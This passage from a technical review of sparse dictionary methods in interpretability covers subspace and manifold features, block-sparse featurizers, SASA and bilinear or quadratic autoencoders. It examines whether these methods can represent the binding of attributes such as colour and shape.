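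## Dictionaries of subspaces and manifolds

So far, each feature has been a single direction with a strength. Some properties do not fit that description well. A colour has a hue and a lightness, for example, and a network may need several dimensions to represent it. A more general model gives each feature its own subspace:

x = Σ Sᵢfᵢ.

Here x is the activation, the columns of the matrix Sᵢ span the subspace of feature i, and the vector fᵢ is the value of that feature on the current input. Most of the fᵢ are zero on any given input. If every subspace has one dimension, the formula reduces to the earlier weighted sum of directions. If fᵢ has more than one entry, its possible values often form a curve or a surface, called a feature manifold.

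A dictionary for this model consists of blocks, each a group of directions that switch on together and span one subspace. Blocks look promising for binding because one block could hold an object's colour and shape together. But these dictionaries were developed to capture curved geometry, and most of their evaluations measure that.

### Irreducible features and the weekday circle

Any two ordinary features can be written side by side as one two-dimensional feature, so the model needs a rule for when a feature really has several dimensions. In 2024 Engels, Michaud and colleagues proposed one in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. Consider the distribution of f over the inputs on which the feature is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits f into two parts, a and b, whose joint distribution has at least one of these forms:

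- p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), so the parts are independent. The feature is then called separable.
- p(a, b) = w·p₁(a)δ(b) + (1 − w)·p₂(a, b), where δ(b) puts all the probability on b = 0. The feature is then a mixture, and on a share w of the inputs it has fewer dimensions. Two features that never occur together have this form, because their values lie on two separate axes.

The standard example of an irreducible feature is the days of the week, which Engels and colleagues found arranged in order around a circle in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral-7B. If day j lies at (cos 2πj/7, sin 2πj/7), the coordinates are not independent, since a first coordinate of 1 forces the second to be 0. Rotating the axes does not remove the dependence, and no line contains more than two of the seven days. Real data rarely match either reducible form exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how close a feature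 comes to each.

Clustering the latents of a sparse autoencoder revealed the circle, which the autoencoder had divided among several latents. Later work found many more such shapes. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) report that Llama-3.1-8B represents ages and temperatures along lines, years along a helix, and colours on a bowl-shaped surface. When they moved activations along these shapes in small steps, for instance from Wednesday towards Thursday, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly, so the shapes affect the model's behaviour.

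### Why flat dictionaries tile manifolds

Suppose a feature takes values on a circle of radius 1, and the dictionary has four latents, pointing right, left, up and down. Reconstructing the point at angle θ takes coefficients of |cos θ| and |sin θ|, whose sum averages 4/π, or about 1.27. A latent that points at the data point needs a coefficient of only 1. Covering the circle densely with latents, which is called tiling, can therefore reduce the average sparsity penalty by up to 21 per cent, even though four latents already reconstruct every point exactly.

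The same incentive favours the latent at 45 degrees, which points along (right + up)/√2, and a composite latent for "red square", which can point along (red + square)/√2. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves a general version. Suppose the data fill a sphere of radius t in a subspace of dᵢ ≥ 2 dimensions, and the dictionary contains an orthonormal basis of that subspace. If the penalty weight λ is below t/√dᵢ, adding any other direction in the subspace lowers the expected loss. The penalty shrinks each active coefficient by λ, which leaves an error of λ along each basis vector. A new unit direction with coordinates c₁, c₂, … overlaps with this error by λΣ|cⱼ| on inputs whose coordinates have the same signs. This overlap exceeds λ, the penalty per unit of activation, unless the direction coincides with a basis vector.

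The proof assumes a penalty on the sum of the coefficients, so it does not apply to TopK autoencoders, which can tile for another reason. Dalili and Mahdavi show that if at most k latents can be active for a feature with dᵢ > k dimensions, the number of directions needed for an error of ε grows at least as fast as (t/ε)^((dᵢ − k)/k). If coefficients can be negative, 16 directions keep the error for a circle with one active latent within 10 per cent of the radius, and 158 keep it within 1 per cent. With two active latents, two directions are enough. In a synthetic test with 16-dimensional features, reducing the number of active latents from 64 to 32 raised the number of latents that mainly represented a feature from about 32 to 647.

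Tiling could also use up latents that rarer features need. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, study when this would happen. They assume that features occupy orthogonal subspaces and that each latent serves one feature, so the expected loss is

Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ),

where pᵢ is the frequency of feature i, nᵢ the number of latents assigned to it, and Lᵢ the loss that remains. Let frequency fall with rank as i^−(1+α) and the loss on each feature fall as n^−β. For a fixed total of N latents, the best allocation makes nᵢ proportional to pᵢ^(1/(1+β)). If α < β, the number of features that get at least one latent grows in proportion to N. If β < α, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), because common manifolds absorb most of the new latents. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times larger finds only five times as many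 features. In one simulation, the most frequent feature was a manifold and all others were single directions, and a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real autoencoders are in this regime, and their experiments give some reason to doubt it. On points from a circle, the loss kept falling until the autoencoders had dozens of latents, and on higher-dimensional spheres until they had more than 10,000. But when the points also varied in distance from the origin, between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about 2dᵢ latents, two for each axis. Features in real networks probably vary in strength too. The loss probably levelled off because these autoencoders use a fixed threshold to activate latents. A threshold that restricts a latent to a narrow arc at radius 1 can keep it inactive everywhere at radius 0.5. TopK autoencoders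 compare latents with one another instead, so the result may not apply to them.

Michaud and colleagues' estimate of α is less convincing. In two public autoencoders for Google's Gemma models, activation frequency falls with rank at slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, from which they infer that α is between about 0.5 and 0.7. But their formula gives a slope of −(1 + α), so if latents matched features one to one, α would be negative and these autoencoders would be in the harmless regime.

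### Capture, shattering and dilution

A dictionary can reconstruct a manifold well and still organise it badly. Bhalla and colleagues define good organisation as capture. A dictionary captures a manifold M to precision ε if there is a fixed set S of at most k_M latents such that

‖x − Σ_{i∈S} zᵢ(x)dᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every x in M,

where dᵢ is the direction of latent i, zᵢ(x) its activation, and k_M the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains M. A circle has one angle but lies in a plane, so k_M is 2. The latents then work as coordinate axes for the whole manifold.

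Latents can tile a manifold in two ways. In shattering, each latent covers its own patch, so moving along the manifold switches one latent off and another on. In dilution, several latents are active at each point, neighbouring points share some of them, and no small group of latents covers the whole manifold.

Bhalla and colleagues produced all three patterns in synthetic data. They built 48 manifolds of eight types, including circles, spheres and helices, in a 128-dimensional space, and formed each input by summing points from four of them. They then trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents, of which between 3 and 25 were active per input. The autoencoders captured the manifolds best with about four active latents. The manifolds shattered with fewer and became diluted with many more.

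For real activations, they trained five designs of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 million tokens of text. For each known manifold, they added latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. Under capture, the explained variance would level off after k_M latents. It levelled off much later, as expected from dilution. On the manifold of years, most autoencoders had some latents for the decade and others for the last digit, which became active every ten years. Goodfire, a company that contributed to the study, gives another example in *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, where one end of the temperature manifold activates a latent labelled as cold weather and the other end activates one labelled as extreme heat.

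Each label is accurate, but neither latent shows that there is a temperature scale. To recover the groups of latents, Bhalla and colleagues fitted a statistical model of which latents switch on together or exclude each other, after allowing for how often each is active. Clusters in this model matched the known manifolds for temperature, colour and political leaning, and revealed a previously unknown one for measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Cosine similarity between decoder directions did not separate the groups, which makes sense because the axes of one plane can be orthogonal.

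These results support the tiling account, but they do not confirm the worry about wasted latents. Dilution means that a manifold uses more latents than it needs. How many rare features the dictionary misses as a result is a separate quantity, and the experiments do not measure it. Bhalla and colleagues consider grouping latents after training a workaround, and would prefer dictionaries whose basic units are geometric. Two such dictionaries appeared in June 2026. (Quadratic latents, which come later, are another way to find manifolds.)

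### Block-sparse featurizers

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, start from the subspace model and ask which sparsity rule fits it. They suppose that each feature is present independently with a small probability, and that its value, when present, is equally likely to lie anywhere in a ball. With Gaussian noise, the most probable code for an activation x is the one that minimises

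½‖x − Σ D_g z_g‖² + λ·(number of blocks with z_g ≠ 0),

where D_g holds the b directions of block g and z_g its b coordinates. The penalty counts active blocks and charges nothing for the coordinates inside them. This removes the incentive to tile, since a point at 45 degrees costs no more than a point on an axis.

Finding the exact minimum is too slow, so a block-sparse featurizer approximates it in one pass. The simplest version works as follows.

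1. A linear encoder computes b coordinates for each block.
2. The featurizer measures the length of each block's coordinate vector, ‖z_g‖.
3. It keeps the k blocks with the greatest lengths and sets the others to zero.
4. It reconstructs the activation as Σ D_g z_g over the remaining blocks.

Training minimises the reconstruction error. Coordinates may be negative, and rotating the axes inside a block changes neither its length nor its contribution, so the meaningful unit is the subspace rather than any individual coordinate. A Grassmannian variant makes the directions in each block orthonormal and reuses them, up to one overall scale, as the encoder. A group-lasso variant replaces the count in step 3 with a penalty on Σ‖z_g‖ and multiplies each block by max(1 − θ/‖z_g‖, 0), which removes blocks shorter than θ.

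On synthetic sums of manifolds, Fel and colleagues matched every feature with its best block and measured how much of the variance in the feature's contribution that block explained. The three versions scored between 0.93 and 0.97, close to the best possible score of 0.99, while a TopK autoencoder's latents scored about 0.53. They also tested another method, MFA, which models each activation with one subspace instead of a sum of several. It scored 0.38, and 0.88 once they added up its subspaces.

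Blocks also give shorter descriptions. A flat code with 64 of 32,768 latents active needs about 664 bits to identify the active latents. A code with 16 of 8,192 four-dimensional blocks active has the same number of coefficients but needs about 164 bits to identify the active blocks. Fel and colleagues compared full description lengths, including coefficients and remaining error, for activations from DINOv3, the successor to the vision transformer mentioned earlier. Blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every dictionary width and sparsity, and the best block size was between two and four dimensions. When blocks could have up to 16 dimensions, the average block used about three.

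Some learned blocks have a clear meaning. Researchers had long known that InceptionV1, an image classifier, has a family of neurons that each detect curves of a particular orientation. One block covered all the orientations. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve objects under a moving sun and found one block in DINOv3 that tracked the amount of light and another that tracked shadow, whatever the object was.

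An independent study, *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026), reports less favourable results. It tested the Grassmannian version on 128 synthetic features, half of them straight lines. Blocks scored 0.77 on average, compared with 0.36 for an autoencoder with the same number of parameters. Grouping the autoencoder's latents after training raised its score to 0.65, or to 0.59 in data where certain features tended to occur together. Post-processing a flat dictionary therefore achieved more than half of the gain from blocks.

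The remaining errors came mainly from splitting, in which two blocks each cover part of one manifold. Splitting occurred even when there were as many blocks as features, and it grew worse when more blocks were active than the input had features. With eight active blocks for four features, every feature split. This matters for real networks, where nobody knows the right number of active blocks. Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced splitting with a rule called Tournament Top-K, which skips a block if its subspace overlaps too much with a stronger active block's subspace. The rule raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 0.77 to 0.90.

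*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) extends the method to models that control robots, and reports blocks for perception, language, body position and task progress. Fel and colleagues suspect that simple blocks are the wrong structure for language models.

### Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders

Dalili and Mahdavi developed a similar dictionary for language models, the Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoder, or SASA. It too computes a coordinate vector for each block and keeps the s longest. The difference is in the objective,

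(1/n) Σⱼ ‖hⱼ − Da(hⱼ)‖² + λ Σₖ ‖DₖEₖ‖∗,

where hⱼ is an activation, a(hⱼ) its block code, and Eₖ and Dₖ the encoder and decoder of block k. The nuclear norm ‖·‖∗ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Penalising it shrinks dimensions that a block hardly uses, so blocks of the same nominal size can adapt to features of different dimensions. In a synthetic test, the penalty reduced the effective dimension of blocks matched to one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, while blocks matched to eight-dimensional features stayed at 7.9. The adjustment is in the right direction but far from complete.

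A recovery theorem also shows that if the data consist of one feature spread evenly over a sphere, only one block is allowed to be active, and λ is positive but small enough, then every best solution uses a single block that spans exactly the feature's subspace. The theorem does not cover sums of several features, which is the case that matters for binding.

The main experiment used layer 7 of GPT-2 Small. SASA had 4,096 six-dimensional blocks with 20 active, and the flat dictionaries had the same total number of directions (24,576) with 120 active. One measure is absorption, which occurs when the main latent for a general feature stays inactive because a more specific latent activates instead. For example, a latent for "starts with S" may stay inactive on an S-word that has its own latent. The table compares SASA with the best flat design on each measure.

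| Measure | Best flat dictionary | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| Full absorption, first letters of words (lower is better) | 21.4% | 8.7% |
| Mean absorption, families such as weekdays (lower is better) | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Predicting the family member (higher is better) | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Language-model performance kept (higher is better) | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Automated interpretability score (higher is better) | 88.4% | 83.2% |

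The first-letter result is the cleanest, since Dalili and Mahdavi scored single coordinates for every dictionary. For families, they scored a whole six-dimensional SASA block against a single flat latent, which favours the block. To predict the member, a classifier could use one SASA block or up to six flat latents, chosen for how well they detect the family. This matches the number of dimensions but disadvantages a shattered dictionary. With one latent per month, six latents identify only six months, and guessing among the others brings accuracy to only 58 per cent. The test shows that one block often contains both the family and the member, such as "weekday" and "Tuesday".

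The blocks also affect behaviour. In Mistral-7B, removing the part of the activation in the month block's subspace lowered the model's probability of naming a month from 86.1 to 40.9 per cent. In prompts where a month was unlikely, adding a vector from that subspace raised the probability from 5.6 to as much as 78.7 per cent, while control vectors raised it to at most 8.3 per cent.

### When a block binds

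None of these papers tests binding in its main experiments, so whether blocks help has to be inferred from the mathematics and from what the learned blocks contain.

In the scene with a red square and a blue circle, one activation vector may represent both objects. If the dictionary has one block for colour and another for shape, the colour block then contains red + blue and the shape block contains square + circle. Swapping the colours changes neither sum, so the pairing of colour with shape is lost, as it is in a flat dictionary with separate latents.

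The extra coordinates can introduce a new confusion when an input contains two colours. On a hue circle with red at 0 degrees, yellow at 60 and green at 120, the unit vectors for red and green add up to the unit vector for yellow. Red and cyan, which are opposite, cancel out, so the colour block would have length zero and the featurizer would drop it. The subspace model does not allow for inputs with two colours, because it gives each feature only one value per input.

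Merging colour and shape into one block does not record which colour belongs to which shape if their vectors are still simply added. Both objects use the same block, so its coordinates contain the same two sums as before, one of the colour vectors and one of the shape vectors.

The first is to let the block represent each coloured shape as a product, such as the outer product red·squareᵀ, which keeps the two scenes distinct. Such a block is a composite latent with coordinates, one subspace that replaces separate latents for "red square", "red circle" and so on. But if colours occupy p dimensions and shapes q, that subspace needs up to pq dimensions.

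The other way is to give each object its own block. If the network applies slot matrix A to the first object and B to the second, one block contains A(red + square) and the other contains B(blue + circle). Adding attributes within a block is harmless because each block contains only one object, so attributes in the same block belong together. Each slot block needs p + q dimensions. Slot blocks differ from the low-rank order subspace found in some language models, which encodes order but not contents.

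| Design | Distinguishes the two scenes | Dimensions | Represents a held-out combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block for colour, one for shape | No | p and q | Yes |
| One shared block, colour plus shape | No | p + q | Yes |
| One shared block, colour times shape | Yes | Up to pq | Only if other combinations span it |
| One block per slot, colour plus shape | Yes | p + q per slot | Yes, if both values have occurred in that slot |

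The last column shows that shared blocks face a conflict between representing new pairings and preserving binding. If colour and shape are added, the vectors for the four coloured shapes satisfy RS = RC + BS − BC, so a block trained without red squares can still represent one. But under the same condition, the scene with a red square and a blue circle has the same vector as the scene with a red circle and a blue square, so the vector no longer shows which colour belongs to which shape.

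Products avoid this conflict only when many values share few dimensions. If eight hues lie in one plane and eight shapes lie in another, the 64 products occupy four dimensions. Leaving out one pairing then makes no difference, because the other 63 still span the space and the encoder is linear within an active block. If the eight hues and eight shapes all have independent directions, the products need 64 dimensions, and the held-out pairing has a dimension that training never used, so the block has the same weakness as a list of composite latents. Manifold geometry could therefore help with binding, but only for attributes that vary along a low-dimensional scale.

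Slot blocks are more attractive, since they handle new pairings without a product. However, they repeat every attribute without linking the copies, like the echo features of a flat dictionary, and training probably would not find them. Block sparsity rewards merging an object's colour and shape, for the same reason that a sparsity penalty favours composite latents. But when every scene has two objects, merging the first object's colour with the second object's colour lowers the penalty just as much. Adding scenes with only one object would favour merging by object, because the first object's colour and shape would then sometimes occur together without the second object's.

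Searching for irreducible features can also split slot blocks. If colour and shape vary independently within an object and their subspaces are orthogonal, a slot block is separable, so it should be divided under the definition of Engels and colleagues. The dictionary would then no longer record that the resulting blocks belong to the same object. A product block does not separate into a colour part and a shape part. If it did, each coloured shape would be a sum and the binding would be lost.

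The blocks that people have found so far seem to represent attributes more than objects. Jerpelea and Ananthram rendered images that varied in colour, shape, position and orientation, and found dedicated blocks for each property. They did not test whether the code preserved the pairing between colour and shape. The lighting block that Fel and colleagues found also represents an attribute, since it responded to all twelve objects. Blocks sometimes merge features, and Jerpelea and Ananthram saw up to three one-dimensional features in one block, but these were unrelated features of a synthetic dataset, not attributes of one object.

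*Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (Chang and Krutsylo, 2026) comes nearest to an object block, using outlines of labelled objects to train block-sparse featurizers. In a dictionary with 75 blocks, the best block for a category was active in 90.6 per cent of the images containing that category, with a false-positive rate of about 5 per cent. A flat or unguided dictionary would spread this information more widely. Each block represents a category, such as baseball gloves, rather than a particular glove. If its coordinates also encoded colour, it could distinguish a red glove and a blue bat from a blue glove and a red bat, but the colours of two gloves in one vector would still mix. The experiments measure how well blocks detect and reconstruct objects, but do not show whether the coordinates encode colour.

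These vision experiments use a separate vector for each image patch. If a colour block and a shape block are active at the same patch, their shared location already suggests that they belong together, much as each comma held its own fact in the small transformer. A harder test would use a single vector for the whole image, as in the case where Huang and colleagues found that a quadratic probe could partly recover binding and a linear probe could hardly recover it at all. In the simplest block-sparse featurizer, the coordinates of an active block are a linear function of the activation, and the only nonlinear step is the choice of blocks. If a linear probe recovers more binding from the code than from the activation, the improvement must therefore come from which blocks are active. A flat TopK dictionary selects each direction separately, whereas a block dictionary of the same size selects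 b directions at a time, so blocks could even do worse on this test.

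## Bilinear autoencoders and quadratic latents

The coordinates of an active block are linear in the activation, but Huang and colleagues recovered far more binding with a quadratic probe than with a linear one. That suggests trying a dictionary whose latents multiply parts of the activation. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) proposed such a dictionary, and *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) developed it further. Both papers are about geometry and neither tests binding, so the second half of this section is inference from the mathematics.

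### From a gated layer to a quadratic latent

Many current language models contain gated linear units. A gated unit applies two matrices, L and R, to its input x, passes one result through a nonlinear function σ, multiplies the two results entry by entry (written ⊙), and mixes the products with a third matrix C:

C(σ(Lx) ⊙ Rx).

The bilinear autoencoder leaves out σ. This costs little in language models themselves, where, according to *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024), layers without the gating function perform only slightly below the standard gated design. What remains is a sum of products of projections. If lⱼ and rⱼ are the j-th rows of L and R, latent i has the value

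zᵢ = Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ(lⱼ·x)(rⱼ·x) = xᵀWᵢx, where Wᵢ = Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ lⱼrⱼᵀ.

This is a quadratic latent, meaning its value is a quadratic function of the activation. Averaging Wᵢ with its transpose does not change zᵢ, so one can treat Wᵢ as symmetric.

Now let X = xxᵀ, the matrix that contains every product of two entries of x. The latent zᵢ is a weighted sum of the entries of X, with the entries of Wᵢ as weights. It is therefore quadratic in x but linear in X. The decoder reuses the same matrices and adds them up:

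X̂ = Σᵢ zᵢWᵢ.

The autoencoder reconstructs X instead of x, and in terms of X it is an ordinary linear autoencoder. For a 1,024-dimensional activation, X has 524,800 distinct entries. Dooms and colleagues used 8,192 latents, too few to copy every entry, so training has to select which products to keep even without a sparsity penalty.

### An example in two dimensions

If x = (2, 1), the rows of X are (4, 2) and (2, 1). If the dictionary has two latents, the squares of the two coordinates, their values are z₁ = 4 and z₂ = 1. Each latent's matrix has a single 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the reconstruction has rows (4, 0) and (0, 1). It misses the two off-diagonal entries, so the squared error is 2² + 2² = 8. The squared entries of X add up to 25, so the normalised error is 8/25, or 32 per cent.

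A third latent can supply the missing off-diagonal entries. If the rows of W₃ are (0, 1/√2) and (1/√2, 0), then z₃ = √2·x₁x₂, which is about 2.83 here. Adding z₃W₃ puts a 2 in both off-diagonal positions and makes the reconstruction exact. For x = (2, −1), the first two latents keep their values and z₃ changes sign. The third latent is zero whenever either coordinate is zero.

X is the same for x = (2, 1) and x = (−2, −1), so a bilinear autoencoder cannot distinguish an activation from its negative. Dooms and colleagues consider this an advantage when both ends of a direction belong to one concept, since a standard autoencoder uses two latents for it. If the two ends hold different features, a squared projection cannot distinguish them. This loss of sign information is limited because activations usually share a component m. The products of m with w then have opposite signs for m + w and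 m − w, and a latent of the form (m·x)(w·x) behaves almost like the linear projection w·x.

### Training

Building X for every token would be far too expensive. Expanding the squared error avoids this:

‖X̂ − X‖² = zᵀKz − 2‖z‖² + ‖x‖⁴, where Kᵢⱼ is the sum of the entrywise products of Wᵢ and Wⱼ.

The first term is the squared size of the reconstruction. The second comes from the overlap of X̂ with X, which is Σzᵢ² because the encoder and decoder share their matrices. In the example with two latents, K is the identity matrix and the formula gives 17 − 34 + 25 = 8, as before. For latents that are single products, Kᵢⱼ is (lᵢ·lⱼ)(rᵢ·rⱼ), so K can be computed from L and R without forming any d × d matrix. This resembles the kernel trick, which replaces calculations in a very large feature space with inner products. The amount of computation still grows with the square of the number of latents.

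For sparsity, Dooms and colleagues wanted a penalty that training could not reduce by simply shrinking all the values. They took a latent's values on the n tokens of a batch as one vector z and used the Hoyer density,

(‖z − b‖₁/‖z − b‖₂ − 1)/(√n − 1),

where b is an offset learned for each latent. With four tokens and b = 0, the values (0, 0, 0, 3) have density 0 and (3, 3, 3, 3) have density 1. Multiplying all the values by ten changes neither result. The offset allows a latent to rest at some other level, so with b = 5 the values (5, 5, 5, 9) also have density 0.

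The penalty compares one latent's values across tokens. It does not limit how many latents respond to the same token, and the latents have no threshold to set small values to exactly zero. When Dooms and Gauderis kept only the k largest values, they needed k above 500 to get competitive reconstructions, while standard autoencoders commonly use a k between 20 and 100. Most values in a bilinear code are small, but this is a weaker form of sparsity than having only a few active features.

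### Three constraints on the matrix

The papers compare three kinds of quadratic latent. This report uses the term "quadratic mixture" for the second kind, which Dooms and colleagues call "composite", to avoid confusion with composite latents such as "red square".

| Kind of latent | Matrix Wᵢ | Where the latent exceeds a positive threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Rank one | wᵢwᵢᵀ | Far from a plane through the origin, on either side |
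| Quadratic mixture | Σⱼ Cᵢⱼwⱼwⱼᵀ, with few non-zero Cᵢⱼ | Outside an ellipsoid if all weights are positive; beyond a hyperboloid if signs differ |
| Unrestricted | Any symmetric matrix | Beyond any quadric surface centred on the origin |

All mixtures share one pool of directions wⱼ. In the experiments the pool had 16,384 members, and training kept only 0.1 per cent of the entries of C, or about 16 per latent on average. The trained versions are a little more flexible than the table indicates, because each member of the pool is a pair of vectors, lⱼ and rⱼ, that need not be equal. Even a nominally rank-one latent can therefore multiply two different projections, in which case its symmetric matrix has rank two.

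Dooms and colleagues describe a sum of two squared projections as a detector for both directions together, and a difference as a detector for one direction without the other. To test this description on some values, let the two directions, w₁ and w₂, be the coordinate axes.

| Input | x₁² + x₂² | x₁² − x₂² | x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
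| (2, 0) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| (2, 1) | 5 | 3 | 2 |

With a threshold of 1.5, the sum picks out (1, 1) from the first three inputs, but it also accepts (2, 0), where the second direction is absent. It can detect that both directions are present only if their strengths are known in advance. The difference has the same weakness, since it is large for (2, 1) even though both directions are present. The product in the last column is a true "and". It is also a quadratic mixture, because x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)², but it squares the two diagonal directions, which matters for binding.

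The papers' argument about selectivity is also weaker than it appears, because it compares linear and quadratic latents at different projection thresholds. Dooms and colleagues show that for a random unit vector x in 1,024 dimensions, (w·x)² exceeds ½ less often than w·x does, by a factor of about 10⁵⁶. But (w·x)² > ½ requires a projection larger than about 0.71 in magnitude, whereas the linear latent only needs 0.5. If both must reach the same magnitude, the quadratic latent responds twice as often, because it accepts both signs.

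A better argument for mixtures is that a single one can cover a whole manifold, whereas flat dictionaries tile manifolds, as Bhalla and colleagues found. Rank two is enough for a circle and rank three for a sphere. The latent's value then indicates that the input lies on the circle, but not where. For example, if the days of the week lie on a circle of radius 1, x₁² + x₂² equals 1 for all seven. Identifying the day requires either projecting the activation onto the eigenvectors of Wᵢ, which are the perpendicular directions in which the latent measures energy, or having more latents for the same plane. A block keeps the coordinates within the plane as part of its code.

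### Results on Qwen 3.5

Dooms and colleagues trained all three kinds on activations from Qwen 3.5, a language model with 0.8 billion parameters. At every even-numbered layer, unrestricted latents reconstructed X best, followed by mixtures and then rank-one latents. Results from Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-1B were consistent with this. Dooms and colleagues conclude that mixtures recover structure that single directions miss.

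The ordering alone is not strong evidence for that. An unrestricted C can represent any sparse C, so with good training it should never do worse. The rank-one version also needs as many directions as latents, so it could not match the mixture version in both numbers, and some of its disadvantage may come from this difference in size. The 2025 experiments on Qwen3-0.6B are more informative because the mixing step compressed 16,384 products into 2,048 mixtures, and at every layer except the first few, the autoencoder still reconstructed X better than the version without mixing.

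The bilinear autoencoders also beat a standard TopK autoencoder at most layers, after a correction for the different targets, which is needed because a small error in reconstructing x becomes roughly twice as large in X. But the standard autoencoder could use only 32 latents per token and the bilinear ones had no such limit, so the comparison does not control for sparsity.

At layer 18, five dimensions were enough to describe most mixtures well, and one was enough for many. Unrestricted latents almost always had high rank, so the low dimensionality comes from the constraint on C, as Dooms and colleagues acknowledge. They also published a viewer that plots activations in the three main dimensions of each mixture. One latent is positive for "for instance" and "for example" and negative for other uses of "for". Another separates uses of "in" by whether a time or a place follows. About a tenth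 of the latents respond to nearly everything and are hard to interpret.

All of this evidence is about reconstruction and appearance. Causal ablation would show whether the language model uses these latents, but Dooms and colleagues leave it to later work. On their project page, *Bilinear Autoencoders*, Dooms and Gauderis call these "early days" and expect much further verification.

### Stable subspaces and unstable latents

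An unusual practical advantage of quadratic latents is that one can compare two trained dictionaries exactly from their weights, without running any text through them. Dooms and colleagues did this for autoencoders that differed only in their sparsity penalty. When they paired each latent in one dictionary with its best match in the other, they found only 15 to 50 per cent agreement. The subspaces that the latents span agreed by more than 90 per cent when the sparsity levels were similar.

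The example with two latents shows how this can happen. Replace x₁² and x₂² by

(x₁² + x₂²)/√2 and (x₁² − x₂²)/√2.

For x = (2, 1), the values change from 4 and 1 to about 3.54 and 2.12, but the reconstruction does not change. Any other rotation of the latents among themselves also leaves it unchanged. Reconstruction can determine which space of products a dictionary retains, but only the sparsity penalty and the constraint on C determine how the dictionary divides that space into latents. A dictionary with one latent for each direction may therefore hold the same information as a dictionary with one latent for "both" and another for "one without the other".

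It is unclear whether the 90 per cent figure measures agreement between dictionaries, because the formula printed in the 2026 paper compares the matrices K, which record how much the latents within each dictionary overlap. Any two dictionaries with nearly orthogonal latents would score highly on that formula, even if they had nothing in common. The 2025 paper instead compares the full maps from X to X̂, which is the right quantity, and reports over 99 per cent agreement between random seeds. Two random 8,192-dimensional subspaces of a 524,800-dimensional space would agree by less than 2 per cent. So the subspaces seem to be stable, whichever formula produced the 90 per cent figure. For single latents, the 2025 paper reports agreement of 0.5 to 0.6, on a scale where an autoencoder compared with itself scores only 0.65 to 0.8.

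Standard autoencoders may behave similarly. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that if two of them reconstruct the data well, and each approximates the data with well-separated flat patches, then the patches they fit to the same region must be similar. This is a reason to study binding in the whole code rather than in single units. A probe's ability to tell two scenes apart using the whole code should be similar across training runs, whereas a latent for "red square" may appear in one run and be missing from the next.

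### Cross terms record co-occurrence

Suppose an activation is the sum of two feature vectors, x = a + b. Then

xxᵀ = aaᵀ + bbᵀ + abᵀ + baᵀ.

The last two terms are the cross terms, and they look like the outer products that can bind a filler to a role. For a symmetric W, the latent's value is

xᵀWx = aᵀWa + bᵀWb + 2aᵀWb.

The final term is present only when both a and b are, so it may seem to indicate that they belong together.

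This reading fails with two objects. If features are added, both example scenes give x = red + square + blue + circle, and therefore the same xxᵀ. This matrix contains a cross term for every pair of the four features, all with the same strength, so red is paired with circle as strongly as with square. An outer-product representation, red·squareᵀ + blue·circleᵀ, contains only the correct pairs because the network multiplies only those vectors. The autoencoder multiplies all the features by each other after they have been added, so its cross terms show only which features occur in the same activation. They also don't encode order, because exchanging a and b leaves a + b, and hence xxᵀ, unchanged.

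The same problem affects a closely related design. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, keep the usual linear encoder and add products of latents to the decoder:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ zᵢaᵢ + λ₂ Σᵢⱼ zᵢzⱼbᵢⱼ + a similar term for triples.

Here bᵢⱼ is a vector that the decoder adds when latents i and j are both active. To keep the number of parameters manageable, these vectors are all combinations of a small shared set of vectors, typically 64. In the motivating example, a standard autoencoder needs a separate latent for "Starbucks", whereas PolySAE can build it from a latent for stars and a latent for coffee. This addresses a weakness of composite latents, because a new combination needs no new latent.

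Koromilas and colleagues also hope to separate composition from co-occurrence, but the product zᵢzⱼ cannot do this because it is non-zero whenever both latents are active, whatever the reason. If the code has one latent each for red, blue, square and circle, all four are active in both scenes, and each product is the same in both. If PolySAE has learned from single objects that red and square together require an extra vector, it will also add that vector to a scene with a red circle and a blue square.

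Their measurements do not resolve this. The strength of the learned interactions was almost uncorrelated with how often two latents were active together (r = 0.06), while the covariance of a standard autoencoder's latents was strongly correlated with it (r = 0.82). This shows that the interactions do not simply copy co-occurrence frequencies, but random interactions would also be uncorrelated with those frequencies. GPT-4o-mini gave 12 per cent of 70,000 sampled pairs a score above 0.9 for matching the combined meaning of their two latents, which is better evidence that some interactions are meaningful. In a steering test on GPT-2 Small, PolySAE's directions moved the intended word up the model's ranking more than a standard autoencoder's directions did for 21 of 27 concepts. However, the steering vector was the sum of two linear decoder directions, so the test did not use the products.

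### When the activation already marks the slots

The outlook improves if the network has marked the roles before the autoencoder sees the activation. With the slot matrices of Wattenberg and Viégas, a scene becomes

x = A(first object) + B(second object).

The products in X now distinguish (A·red)(A·square)ᵀ, two attributes of the first object, from (A·red)(B·square)ᵀ, attributes of different objects. Suppose we want one latent that detects a red square in either slot. A suitable quadratic latent is

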